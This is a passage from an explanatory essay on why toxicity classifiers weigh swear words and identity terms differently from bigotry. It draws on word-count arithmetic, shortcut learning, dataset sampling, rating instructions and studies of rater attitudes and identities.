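The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a classifier can give identity terms less weight than profanity and still give them too much. A swear word usually raises the score more than "gay" does, but in a neutral sentence "gay" should have almost no effect.

The main disagreement is over whether classifiers should give words about groups more weight or less. More weight looks like an obvious remedy if classifiers miss bigotry, and less weight looks equally obvious if they flag harmless comments. Whether either change would work depends on the difference between a word's average weight and its reliability. Average weight is how far the word moves scores up or down overall, while reliability is how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless comments that contain the word.

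Dixon and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier and three sets of comments, containing "tall", "average" or "short". They measure how well it separates toxic comments from harmless ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC is 0.93 within each set, so the classifier sorts comments containing "short" as well as the others. But it scores all comments containing "short" too high, and many harmless ones outscore toxic comments containing "tall". The AUC drops to 0.79 when the three sets are combined.

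"Short" has too much weight on average but good reliability, and this is easy to repair by subtracting some amount from the score of every comment that contains it. Borkan and colleagues later proposed measures for distinguishing such differences in the scores.

Changing the weight of a word like "racism" cannot correct its scores if they are too high in some sentences and too low in others. Quartz reported that "racism is bad" scored 60% and "racism is good" scored 35%, so a site with a threshold of 50% would have removed the first and kept the second. Taking 20 points off every sentence containing "racism" would lower the first to 40%, and the site would keep it, but the second would fall to 15%. Adding 20 points would raise the second to 55%, and the site would remove it, but the first would rise to 80%.

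A single pair from 2017 proves little about classifiers in general, and "bad" and "good" probably affected the scores too. Röttger and colleagues ran a larger test, though of a different score. Perspective flagged 96% of hateful sentences such as "[group] lives do not matter" and 96% of harmless ones such as "No [group] deserves to die". Its flags therefore didn't distinguish the two kinds of sentence, which a test of only the hateful ones would have missed.

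Real comments are less extreme. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several classifiers on Civil Comments, where 14.9% of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. They report that false positives and false negatives were both two to three times as common in comments that mentioned an identity. That would be direct evidence that identity terms cause both kinds of error.

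Their false negative rates of 3% to 9% can't be right as printed, however. Classifiers that missed so few toxic comments would have had much higher AUCs than the 0.71 to 0.76 that Reichert and colleagues report for the same models. The figures make sense if they are shares of all comments, not just the toxic ones. On that reading, their logistic regression model missed about 54% of toxic comments that mentioned an identity and about 44% of other toxic comments. It wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity and about 1.1% of other harmless comments. Both error rates were therefore higher for comments that mentioned an identity, but the relative increase was much larger for false positives.

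Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) argue in *TOXIGEN* that a classifier that relies on mentions of minorities learns little about what a sentence means, so it both flags harmless statements and misses toxic ones. Their example of a harmless statement that classifiers flagged is "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". One of the toxic statements that classifiers missed describes people as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment". It refers to its target only as "they", so no weight on an identity term could have caught it.

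In Hartmann and colleagues' tests on this collection, Perspective was too lenient, missing 75.4% of the hateful statements. Nearly all the statements in the collection avoid slurs and swear words, and the harmless ones mention minority groups just as the hateful ones do. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, so in 2024 an identity term alone was rarely enough to trigger it. Its AUC was 0.83, meaning it usually scored hateful statements above harmless ones, though most of both fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate in this collection, but it would also have flagged more harmless posts on HateXplain, where Perspective was already flagging 42% of them.

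## First explanation: how often a word appears and how consistently it is labelled

A classifier learns to give a word a large weight if the word occurs in many training comments and raters labelled nearly all of them toxic. The weight is smaller if the word is rare or also occurs in many harmless comments. This could explain why a classifier treats swearing as worse than bigotry, or "gay" as an insult, even if nobody decided that it should.

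### The weight of a word in a word-count model

The arithmetic is clearest in naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each word in a comment as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that a share p of all comments is toxic, and a share q of the comments containing a certain word. Bayes' rule connects the two through their odds, meaning the ratio of toxic to harmless comments:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × (share of toxic comments with the word / share of harmless comments with the word)

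The fraction in brackets is how many times commoner the word is in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the model can add up the evidence from several words:

weight = ln(share of toxic comments with the word / share of harmless comments with the word) = logit(q) − logit(p)

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). If comments that contain the word are toxic as often as comments in general, the weight is zero, whatever the word means.

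q is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, would have a q of 100% and an infinite weight. A common remedy, called smoothing, adds imaginary comments that are toxic at the average rate. The table below uses 50, of which 4 are toxic. Its word counts are invented, but the average rate of 8% is close to the 7.99% that *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports.

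| Word (invented counts) | Comments with the word | Toxic | Share toxic | Share after smoothing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 86% | 4.3 |
| "racist" | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 38% | 2.0 |
| A rare slur | 10 | 9 | 90% | 22% | 1.2 |
| "worst" | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 15% | 0.7 |

For the swear word, the smoothed share is 904 out of 1,050, which has a logit of 1.82. The logit of 8% is −2.44, so the difference is about 4.3. The smoothed share is also the score the model would give a comment in which no other word mattered, so at a threshold of 0.5, only the swear word could get a comment flagged by itself.

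The slur is as reliable a sign of toxicity as the swear word, and without smoothing both would have a weight of 4.6. The slur's weight falls to 1.2 because the 50 imaginary comments outnumber its 10 real ones. Smoothing is reasonable here, since nine toxic comments out of ten could be luck, but it can give a word most people find far more offensive than "damn" a lower weight. If the slur appeared in about 30 comments and the same proportion were toxic, it would have a higher weight than "racist".

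More data wouldn't raise the weight of "racist" in the same way. Its weight is low because 600 of the 1,000 comments containing it are harmless, such as complaints about racism or reports of it, and a larger collection would presumably have the same proportion of harmless comments. "Worst" has the same problem to a greater degree. People use it about films, weather and government policies, so comments containing it are toxic only a little more often than average.

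The formula also explains why some identity terms score too high. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Without smoothing, the formula gives "gay" a weight of about 2.5, more than "racist" has in the invented example, but gives "black" only about 0.2.

The formula does not account for words occurring together. Logistic regression sets all its weights jointly, so words that tend to appear in the same comments share the weight. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu, 2021) prints some toxic news comments that contain "racist". One reads "So like every other racist, he's a hypocrite", and another calls opponents of immigration "weak, lying, racist whiners". A model that already has large weights on "hypocrite" and "whiners" can score such comments correctly even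 if its weight on "racist" is small.

### Shortcuts in neural networks

A neural network could learn that "racist" is an insult after "you" and a topic in a news report. Whether it does depends on what training rewards. When a model trains on cross-entropy, each comment changes the weights of its words in proportion to y − s, the difference between the comment's label and its score. If every comment starts with a score of 0.08, the total change to a word's weight is proportional to n × (q − 0.08), where n is the number of comments containing the word and q is their average label. In the invented example, this product is 820 for the swear word, 320 for "racist", 70 for "worst" and 8.2 for the slur.

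So the push on the swear word is 100 times the push on the slur, even though both words are equally reliable. In a neural network the push is spread over many numbers, but common, consistent words still dominate early training, and training is often short. Karimi and colleagues, for instance, went through their training comments only once because more training didn't improve the results.

Researchers call this outcome shortcut learning. The model learns a pattern that works on its training data, then makes mistakes on comments where the pattern doesn't hold. A shortcut can lower toxicity scores as well as raise them. Ebert and colleagues found that almost 1% of the Wikipedia training comments were automatic messages beginning "redirect talk:", all of them harmless, and that BERT had apparently learned to treat this phrase as a strong sign of a harmless comment.

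Their word-insertion test, described earlier, also helps to separate frequency from consistency. They chose one list of ten words by pointwise mutual information, which here amounts to ln(q / p). This measures how consistently a word occurs in toxic comments, regardless of how common it is, though they excluded words with fewer than 20 occurrences. Inserting these words raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.41 for the ten most influential words.

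Five words are on both lists, so the difference comes from the other five on each. These include "nipple", "lick" and "sucker" on the list chosen for consistency, and "shit", "stupid" and "idiot" on the list of influential words. On average, the five influential words must have raised the probability by about 0.2 more than the five consistent ones. They were also much more common in the toxic test comments, which fits the idea that frequency matters separately from consistency. But Ebert and colleagues had picked them because the model relied on them, so some advantage was guaranteed.

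A harder test is to give a model many harmless comments that contain typical toxic words. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, put together 30,000 Civil Comments, half of them toxic. Of the 15,000 harmless ones, 8,000 contained words that raters had often marked as toxic in other comments. They trained several models on 14,000 of the comments and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
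|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17% | 18% |
| BERT, trained on whole-comment labels | 33% | 4% |
| BERT, also trained on which words raters had marked | 12% | 10% |

Ordinary BERT can use context, but it still flagged a third of the harmless comments, about twice as many as logistic regression. That doesn't make it a worse classifier overall, because it also missed far fewer toxic comments, and with a higher threshold it would have flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. The third model did much better than ordinary BERT, so whole-comment labels seem to be a poor way of teaching a model which uses of a word are harmful.

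Context does change a word's effect, though sometimes only because the model has learned another shortcut. The third model wrongly flagged "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man" and gave "brown" a toxicity score of 0.53. When Xiang and colleagues replaced "suspect" with other nouns, the score for "brown" fell to 0.33 with "girl" and 0.14 with "mom", and rose to 0.72 with "prisoner" and 0.97 with "scammer". The model was using the context, but it had learned to associate "brown" with words for criminals.

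A word-count model counts each spelling as a separate word, so disguising a swear word makes it rarer and lowers its weight. If the 1,000 comments with the invented swear word used 20 different spellings equally often, each spelling would have a weight of 2.4 instead of 4.3. Real commenters write "I.d.i.o.t.s" and "a-hole" for this reason. Paraschiv and colleagues found that their neural networks recognized "f\*cking nasty" but missed "you don't know s\*\*\*", which hides more of the word.

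BERT splits unfamiliar spellings into pieces, which is why the stray "ck" in an earlier example looked like a swear word. Xiang and colleagues report a similar error with "magnificient", a misspelling of "magnificent". Their model gave its last piece, "nt", a toxicity score of 0.98, probably because "ignorant" and "arrogant" end the same way. Splitting words can also help, because a model that works with pieces can apply what it has learned about "stupid" to "stupidest", while a word-count model has to learn "stupidest" from its few occurrences.

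Rarity should also matter less for slurs in BERT than in the invented example. BERT learns from a huge amount of ordinary text before it is trained on labelled comments. Yin and Zubiaga (2022) point out in *Hidden behind the obvious* that it will already have learned the offensive meanings of slurs and swear words by then. A slur with ten labelled examples can get a high score because people used it like other slurs in the earlier text. That may be why Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial classifiers reacted so strongly to the n-word.

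### The words that raters mark as toxic

Applying the formula requires the share of comments containing "racist" or "worst" that raters labelled toxic, and none of these studies reports it. The closest substitute is the competition data described earlier, in which new raters highlighted the toxic parts of toxic comments. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that this dataset contains 10,629 comments.

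Most of the highlighted passages were single words. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports an average length of 2.29 words and a maximum of 176. Raters described more than 6,000 of the 7,939 training comments as insulting, so insults could affect the counts far more than other kinds of abuse could.

The short program by Karimi and colleagues used only two facts about each word: how often it occurred, and its toxicity ratio, meaning the number of times raters marked it divided by the number of times it occurred. As mentioned earlier, this was enough for an F1 of 0.63. Only ten words met their strictest requirements of 40 occurrences and a ratio of 0.70:

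| Word | Frequency | Toxicity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| hypocrite | 75 | 0.88 |
| idiot | 557 | 0.84 |
| idiots | 353 | 0.81 |
| stupid | 973 | 0.78 |
| stupidity | 223 | 0.77 |
| hypocrites | 44 | 0.76 |
| idiotic | 98 | 0.74 |
| shit | 56 | 0.72 |
| moron | 147 | 0.71 |
| scum | 52 | 0.70 |

Nine of the ten are insults or closely related words, and only one is an obscenity.

The program reached 0.63 only with a longer list, which required just 20 occurrences and a ratio of 0.40 for each word. Much of what raters mark as toxic therefore consists of words they often leave unmarked elsewhere, and a classifier that relied only on the most consistently labelled words would miss it.

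Other competitors' results also suggest that simple counting works fairly well. A more refined word list scored 0.65, the winning system 0.71 and random guessing 0.12. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues seem to have found the opposite a year later in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (2022). Looking words up scored 0.41 and a neural network scored 0.63, and they concluded that whether a word is toxic depends on context.

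That comparison is unfair to word lists. The look-up program marked every word that had appeared in a highlighted passage, without checking its ratio, so it could mark "of" because somebody had highlighted "piece of crap". Nearly half of the 11,000 comments in this larger set had no passage that most raters agreed on, and a program could score on those only by marking nothing. A program that never marked any words would have scored about 0.45, more than the look-up program did.

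Those comments are better evidence than the scores that context matters. Earlier raters had found them toxic, but the new raters reached no majority on which words made them so. One complains about "all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". It contains no offensive words, so word weights couldn't explain why people object to it. Some of the missing passages also reflect disagreement among raters, which the next section covers.

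### "Racist" and the superlatives

The strict list left out "racist" either because the word was too rare or because raters marked it too inconsistently. Xiang and colleagues counted it 97 times inside highlighted passages in about 10,000 comments from the same collection, compared with 1,085 times for "stupid". Karimi and colleagues trained on about four-fifths as many comments, so "racist" almost certainly met the minimum of 40. It must therefore have failed on the ratio, meaning that raters marked it in less than 70% of its uses, even in toxic comments.

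Raters marked "crap" 127 times, "ass" 102 times and "damn" 100 times, but these milder swear words aren't on the strict list either. So "racist" isn't unusual in being marked inconsistently, and the statistical explanation doesn't predict that every swear word will outweigh it.

"Sexist" and the superlatives are harder to judge because none of them is among the 20 words that raters marked most often, a list that ends with "shit" at 62 marks. They might be rare in toxic comments, or common but usually left unmarked.

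A more serious problem with these ratios is that every comment in the set had already been judged toxic. The formula compares toxic comments with harmless ones, but the ratios leave out the harmless ones. In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 comments with "racist" are toxic. If raters marked the word in 250 of those 400, its ratio would be 0.63, and it would still be 0.63 if there were 6,000 harmless comments with "racist" instead of 600. The ratio therefore overstates how consistently a word indicates toxicity when the word is common in harmless comments, as "racist" and "worst" probably are.

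Still, the raters' marks resemble what classifiers learn. Some competitors trained ordinary classifiers on whole-comment labels, then used attribution methods to find the words that mattered most. Compared with the raters' marks, these words scored 0.59 for logistic regression and 0.60 for BERT. The similar scores suggest that the two kinds of model rely on many of the same words.

Relying on frequent words also causes errors. Paraschiv and colleagues found that their best submitted model marked "stupid", "dumb" and "crap" as toxic throughout the test comments, which they attribute to how often these words appear in the training passages. About 394 of the 2,000 test comments had no agreed toxic passage, but the model marked text as toxic in 295 of them.

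Superlatives seem to get a low weight mainly because of how people use them. An ending like "-est" intensifies praise as well as abuse. "Best" counted as a sign of a harmless tweet in an earlier example, and "dopest" is praise even though it raised Perspective's scores. "Worst" is always negative, but it often describes a thing, and criticizing a thing seldom makes a comment toxic.

In the earlier film review example, "worst" was a strong sign of a bad review because people who use the word about a film usually disliked it. The same word can be a weak signal in another task, even with the same meaning, because its strength depends on how the texts containing it are labelled.

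### How collecting comments by keyword changes the counts

Abuse is rare, so researchers building a dataset usually look for ways to find more of it. Their method can affect a word's weight, because the formula depends on the share of toxic comments that contain the word and the share of harmless comments that do. Adding more toxic comments at random leaves both shares, and therefore the weight, the same on average. Searching by keyword changes both shares. If someone collected only comments containing a particular swear word, it would appear in 100% of both the toxic and the harmless comments, and its weight would be zero.

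Yin and Zubiaga compared three collections of social media posts, using lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The Davidson collection combines posts found by searching for slurs and other words from such a list with more posts by the same users. Founta's posts were chosen from a random sample using word lists and negative sentiment. AbuseEval came from searches for milder terms, such as "you are" and "gun control". The table counts any slur or swear word as a single keyword and applies the formula to their counts. "Harmful" covers posts labelled either abusive or offensive.

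| Collection | Harmful posts with a keyword | Harmless posts with a keyword | Weight of a keyword | Abusive posts without a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 82% | 8% | 2.3 | 2,292 of 4,965 |
| AbuseEval | 32% | 6% | 1.6 | 2,163 of 2,927 |
| Davidson | 99.8% | 96% | 0.04 | 22 of 1,430 |

Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each collection and measured how often it flagged harmless posts that contained a keyword. It did this most often on Founta, less often on AbuseEval and much less often on Davidson, the same order as the weights in the table. This is some of the best evidence for the statistical explanation because it connects the counts to a neural network's errors. But there are only three collections, and they also differ in their instructions to raters.

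Keyword searches leave out abuse that contains no slur or swear word. Such posts make up nearly three-quarters of the abusive posts in AbuseEval, but only 1.5% of those in Davidson (last column). Davidson on its own could therefore give the impression that such abuse hardly exists, and a classifier trained on it would have only 22 examples to learn from. The other two collections have more examples, but BERT still tended to classify posts without keywords as harmless on all three.

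Searches also affect slurs and swear words differently. In Founta and AbuseEval, swear words were much more common than any type of slur, but in Davidson, gender-related slurs were more common than swear words. Ethnic slurs in Founta were about five times as common in abusive posts as in other posts, so a classifier would give them a large weight. In Davidson, they were also common in harmless posts, partly because the search had brought in many friendly uses. A classifier can therefore give a slur less weight either because it is rare or because it appears in both abusive and harmless posts.

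Choosing comments with an existing classifier can have a similar effect. *MuTox* used Detoxify to select many of its English and Spanish recordings for rating, so abuse that Detoxify couldn't recognize was less likely to enter the dataset. For 28 other languages, it also used a list of toxic words, but took at most 200 sentences for each word so that a few common words wouldn't dominate.

Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection was a random sample of comments plus comments by blocked users, and its other main collection, Civil Comments, was the archive of a whole commenting service. Neither was gathered by keyword search, so keyword searches can't explain the weights of classifiers trained on them. Those weights reflect how people on those sites wrote and how raters judged their comments.

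They may not suit another site. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, made word lists from toxicity ratios in Civil Comments and in HateXplain, whose posts come from Twitter and Gab. They then tested each list, and BERT, on marking toxic words in both collections:

| Method | Tested on HateXplain | Tested on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Word list from the same collection | 0.65 | 0.60 |
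| Word list from the other collection | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| BERT trained on the same collection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| BERT trained on the other collection | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Best ready-made list of abusive words | 0.47 | 0.46 |

BERT transferred better than the word lists made from ratios, as one would expect if it had learned more than counts. But its score still fell so much that a ready-made list, built from neither collection, did better on both.

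## Second explanation: what raters were asked and who they were

The arithmetic in the last section takes the raters' labels as given. If raters call 90% of the comments with a certain swear word toxic, a classifier will learn a large weight for that word, whether or not those labels are right. The second explanation is that the weighting was already in the labels before training, either because the instructions steered raters towards rude words or because the raters minded swearing more than bigotry.

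### The rating form

Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters joined the two conditions with "or", so raters could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, reproduce the form they used, which follows a template from 2018. Raters answer five questions about each comment, in this order:

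| Question | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Profanity | Does it contain "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language"? |
| Insult | Is it inflammatory, stereotyping, insulting or negative towards a person or group? |
| Threat | Does it threaten anyone or encourage harm? |
| Identity attack | Is it a "negative, discriminatory, or hateful comment against a group of people"? |
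| Toxicity | Is it very toxic, toxic or not toxic, or is the rater unsure? |

A rater can answer the profanity question by looking for swear words, but to answer the identity attack question, they have to work out what the writer means, whom the comment is aimed at, and whether the hostility is about race, religion, sex or something similar. Sarcasm makes this much harder, especially for raters who can't see the comment being replied to.

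Raters also have instructions to lean towards "yes" or "maybe" when in doubt about an insult, but the form has no such advice for identity attacks. They rate toxicity last, soon after checking the comment for swear words, which might make swearing weigh more in their final judgement. This is speculation, since Goyal and colleagues didn't vary the order.

The wording of the toxicity levels matters more. A "toxic" comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Only the next level up, "very toxic", mentions hatred, and it covers comments that are "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful". To label a comment "toxic" when it is polite and hateful, but not very hateful, a rater has to call it unreasonable or guess whether it would drive somebody away.

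It is hard to guess whether a comment will drive people away, because hostile comments don't reliably do so. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. They also cite research showing that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than others. Rudeness is easier to judge, so raters probably base most of their labels on it.

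Results from Goyal and colleagues seem to confirm that profanity is the easier question. They had three groups of raters judge the same comments and counted how often a group's average differed from the control group's by at least one point. The averages differed by that much for about 12% of comments when raters judged toxicity, 8.5% for insults and 6% for identity attacks, but only 0.8% for profanity.

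But threats produced even less disagreement, 0.5% or below, even though recognizing a threat also takes judgement. Obscenity and threats are both rare in Civil Comments, the source of these comments, so raters may have agreed mainly because the answer was nearly always "no". The toxicity figure isn't quite comparable with the others, since raters scored toxicity on a four-point scale and the rest on three-point scales.

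### What people take "toxic" to mean

Raters also bring their own understanding of the word. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, ran a pilot in which they asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Each person saw only one of the three words. Two researchers sorted the 225 usable answers into themes, and the ranges below show where they differed:

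| Theme | "Toxic" | "Hateful" | "Offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting or demeaning | 58–62% | 55% | 42–44% |
| Identity attack or racism | 33–34% | 39–41% | 33–35% |
| Profane or obscene | 19% | 12% | 21% |
| Threatening | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Off-topic or not constructive | 9–11% | 0% | 3% |

Insults come first by a wide margin, which fits the large weights that classifiers give to words like "idiot". Profanity comes third, well behind identity attacks, so the word "toxic" doesn't by itself lead people to put swearing before bigotry. Asking about "hateful" comments instead would shift the emphasis a little, but with fewer than 80 people per word, the shift could be chance. People may also say they look for racism but then look for swear words when they have hundreds of comments to get through.

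### Hateful or merely offensive

Jigsaw tried to stop its raters from reacting to swear words alone. It told them not to label friendly swearing as toxic (an instruction Surge AI reported), on the grounds that such swearing is unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion. One of the examples on Goyal and colleagues' form is "That's fucking amazing! thanks for sharing." If raters had always followed this guidance, the labels would not be biased against friendly swearing, and its high toxicity scores would have to come from the way the model learns.

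Raters on other projects don't always seem to read so carefully. Surge found "Hot damn" and "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" labelled as anger in GoEmotions, a Google collection of Reddit comments sorted by emotion. Surge blames the errors on raters in India who, it says, weren't fluent enough in English and went by the swear words. But Surge chose its ten examples by hand, and they come from a different task with different instructions.

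*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) is a better example because its raters got a similar warning. The researchers collected tweets containing words from a list of hate speech terms and asked at least three people to sort each one as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They told raters to consider the context and not to treat a word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech.

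Of the 24,802 tweets, a majority of raters called only 5% hate speech and 76% merely offensive. So raters can separate hate speech from offensive language when the form offers both options. If the form had offered only "toxic" and "not toxic", raters would presumably have labelled most of the tweets in both categories "toxic", and only about 6% of the toxic tweets would have been hate speech. A classifier trained on such labels would mainly learn to recognize offensive language.

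Some raters still seem to have ignored the warning. They labelled one tweet as hate speech although it called for a boycott of an American football team because the team's name was a slur. Davidson and colleagues suspect that raters skimmed the tweet and reacted to the slur. Raters also missed hate speech without slurs, such as a tweet saying that white people needed weapons against "subhuman trash". The classifier labelled that tweet as hate speech, so a model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

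Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or is meant to demean its members, which could easily include contempt for women. But they found that raters tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive. The researchers got this impression from reading the tweets, not from a count. The milder label was sometimes right, since some of the tweets quoted rap lyrics or used the words casually.

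The choice of label can therefore change a slur's weight even if the tweets stay the same. A derogatory word for women would get a large weight in a model trained to find offensive tweets and a much smaller one in a model trained to find hate speech.

Raters can also disagree without being careless. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and kept each rater's answer separate. Having five answers per comment helped them distinguish genuine differences of opinion from mistakes. A majority label or an average hides that distinction, and the genuine differences may depend on who the raters are.

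### How raters' beliefs affect their ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant study of the raters themselves because it compares swearing with racism directly. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five were harmless posts with swear words, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". Five were anti-Black but contained no swear words, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The other five were in African American English, which a later section covers.

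The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how these correlate with their ratings of offensiveness, where 1 would be a perfect positive relationship, −1 a perfect negative one and 0 none:

| Rater's attitude | Posts with swear words | Anti-Black posts |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| Belief in one "correct" English | 0.11 | −0.15 |
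| Racist beliefs | Not significant | −0.51 |

Raters with any of the first three attitudes tended to find swearing more offensive and racism less so. If Jigsaw had happened to hire many such raters, its labels would lean towards profanity and away from bigotry, as the second explanation says. But the correlations with swearing are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so traditional values account for only about 6% of the differences in how raters judged the swearing. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the differences in how they judged anti-Black posts.

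The average ratings suggest the opposite. White raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness and Black raters gave them 3.85, even though none of the posts contained a swear word. So ordinary raters can recognize politely worded racism and find it offensive. This may have been easier for them than for Jigsaw's raters, because Sap and colleagues also asked them directly how racist each post was.

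In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. People with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but there was no longer a significant link with traditional values or politics.

Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for those 571 posts with the ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates anti-Black posts much as people high in racist beliefs do. But a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't show that either set is too low. The difference between the two correlations also just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call this part of their study a pilot.

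We don't know whether any of this applies to Jigsaw's labels. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can't check whether they were unusually traditional or tolerant of racism.

### How raters' identities affect their ratings

Goyal and colleagues formed three groups of American raters: two from groups that identity attacks target, African Americans and LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. All were aged 18 to 35 and had passed the same screening test. Each group gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither.

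On average, the groups differed little. The control group's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.905 times the LGBTQ group's and 0.942 times the African American group's. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments identity attacks, the control group would do so for about 9.1%. For toxicity, the control group's odds were 0.957 times the LGBTQ group's and did not differ significantly from the African American group's.

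These small averages hide larger disagreements in both directions. The table shows some of the comments on which the groups differed most, with the share of raters who called each one toxic:

| Comment | Control group | Targeted group | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) | 0.50 |
| An objection to "'he did this because he is gay' bigotry" | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) | 0.77 |
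| A claim that homosexuality deviates from "normal human behavior" | 0% | 100% (LGBTQ) | 0.74 |
| A complaint that a story left out that "the killer was black" | 0% | 100% (African American) | 0.38 |

The control group rated sympathy for gay people and a complaint about bigotry as toxic, but rated two hostile comments as not toxic. Training on labels like these would raise the weights of identity terms and of accusation words such as "bigotry", even if nothing were wrong with the model.

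However, these are among the most extreme cases out of 25,500, and each percentage comes from five people. If two groups of five raters decided by tossing coins, they would split perfectly along group lines about once in every 500 comments. Comments with large disagreements mentioned one of the identities 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for those without such disagreements. This is better evidence that identity matters, though comments that mention an identity may also divide people within a group.

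Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT model on each group's labels and tested it on Röttger and colleagues' hate speech sentences. The AUC was 0.79 with the LGBTQ group's labels, 0.75 with the control group's and 0.71 with the African American group's. Perspective scored 0.66, despite having far more training data. Rater identity can't be the main reason for Perspective's lower score, because the model trained on the control group's labels also outperformed it. The BERT models may have done better because of the choice of training comments, two-thirds of which mentioned an identity.

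The raters' identity did affect how the models handled identity terms. Compared with the control model, the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was better at scoring harmless sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" or "Muslim" below toxic sentences about other groups. The one trained on African American raters' labels improved on "Muslim" but got worse on "gay" and "queer", so hiring raters from one targeted group evidently doesn't protect every other group.

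Kumar and colleagues' main survey was much larger, with 17,280 Americans rating 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Other things being equal, being LGBTQ raised the odds that someone would call a comment toxic by 64%. Goyal and colleagues found a far smaller effect, perhaps because their raters had all passed a test on how to apply the definitions. Regularly seeing other people attacked online lowered the odds by 22%, possibly because people get used to it.

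At least one rater disagreed with the others on 85% of the comments. This overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues chose many in the range where opinions divide. But even when Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the raters considered it toxic.

Demographic groups explain only part of this disagreement. Choosing a separate score threshold for each group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. Some of the larger gain may come from fitting chance patterns, since each person rated only 20 comments, but people in the same group clearly differ a good deal.

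### Whose judgement removes comments

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used Kumar and colleagues' ratings to work out who benefits when a crowd decides what to remove. Participants had also said whether each comment should stay up. Women wanted to remove slightly more comments than men did (33% versus 30%), and lesbian, gay and bisexual people slightly more than others (33% versus 31%). Asian participants wanted to remove the most, at 39%.

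Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the participants, let one member decide on each comment, and measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group of users perceived. They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix of moderators. When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Across four realistic mixes, the reduction for Black users was 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group, even when the team matched the American population. The reduction was 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual users and 14% to 18% for other users.

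Part of this pattern may come from the method. Each comment had only about five raters, and the moderator who decided on it was one of them. If that moderator was gay, their own toxicity rating could count towards what gay users perceived, so gay moderators would appear to protect gay users even if everyone judged alike. Chen and Lee also ran versions with larger panels, using a model to estimate the decisions of people who hadn't rated a comment. The gaps remained, so the method is less likely to have produced all of them.

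The simulation doesn't separate swearing from bigotry, so it can't show that a typical crowd is stricter about profanity. It does suggest that recruiting a representative crowd wouldn't protect every group equally, because the majority's view would still decide most cases.

### When a large weight on profanity is correct

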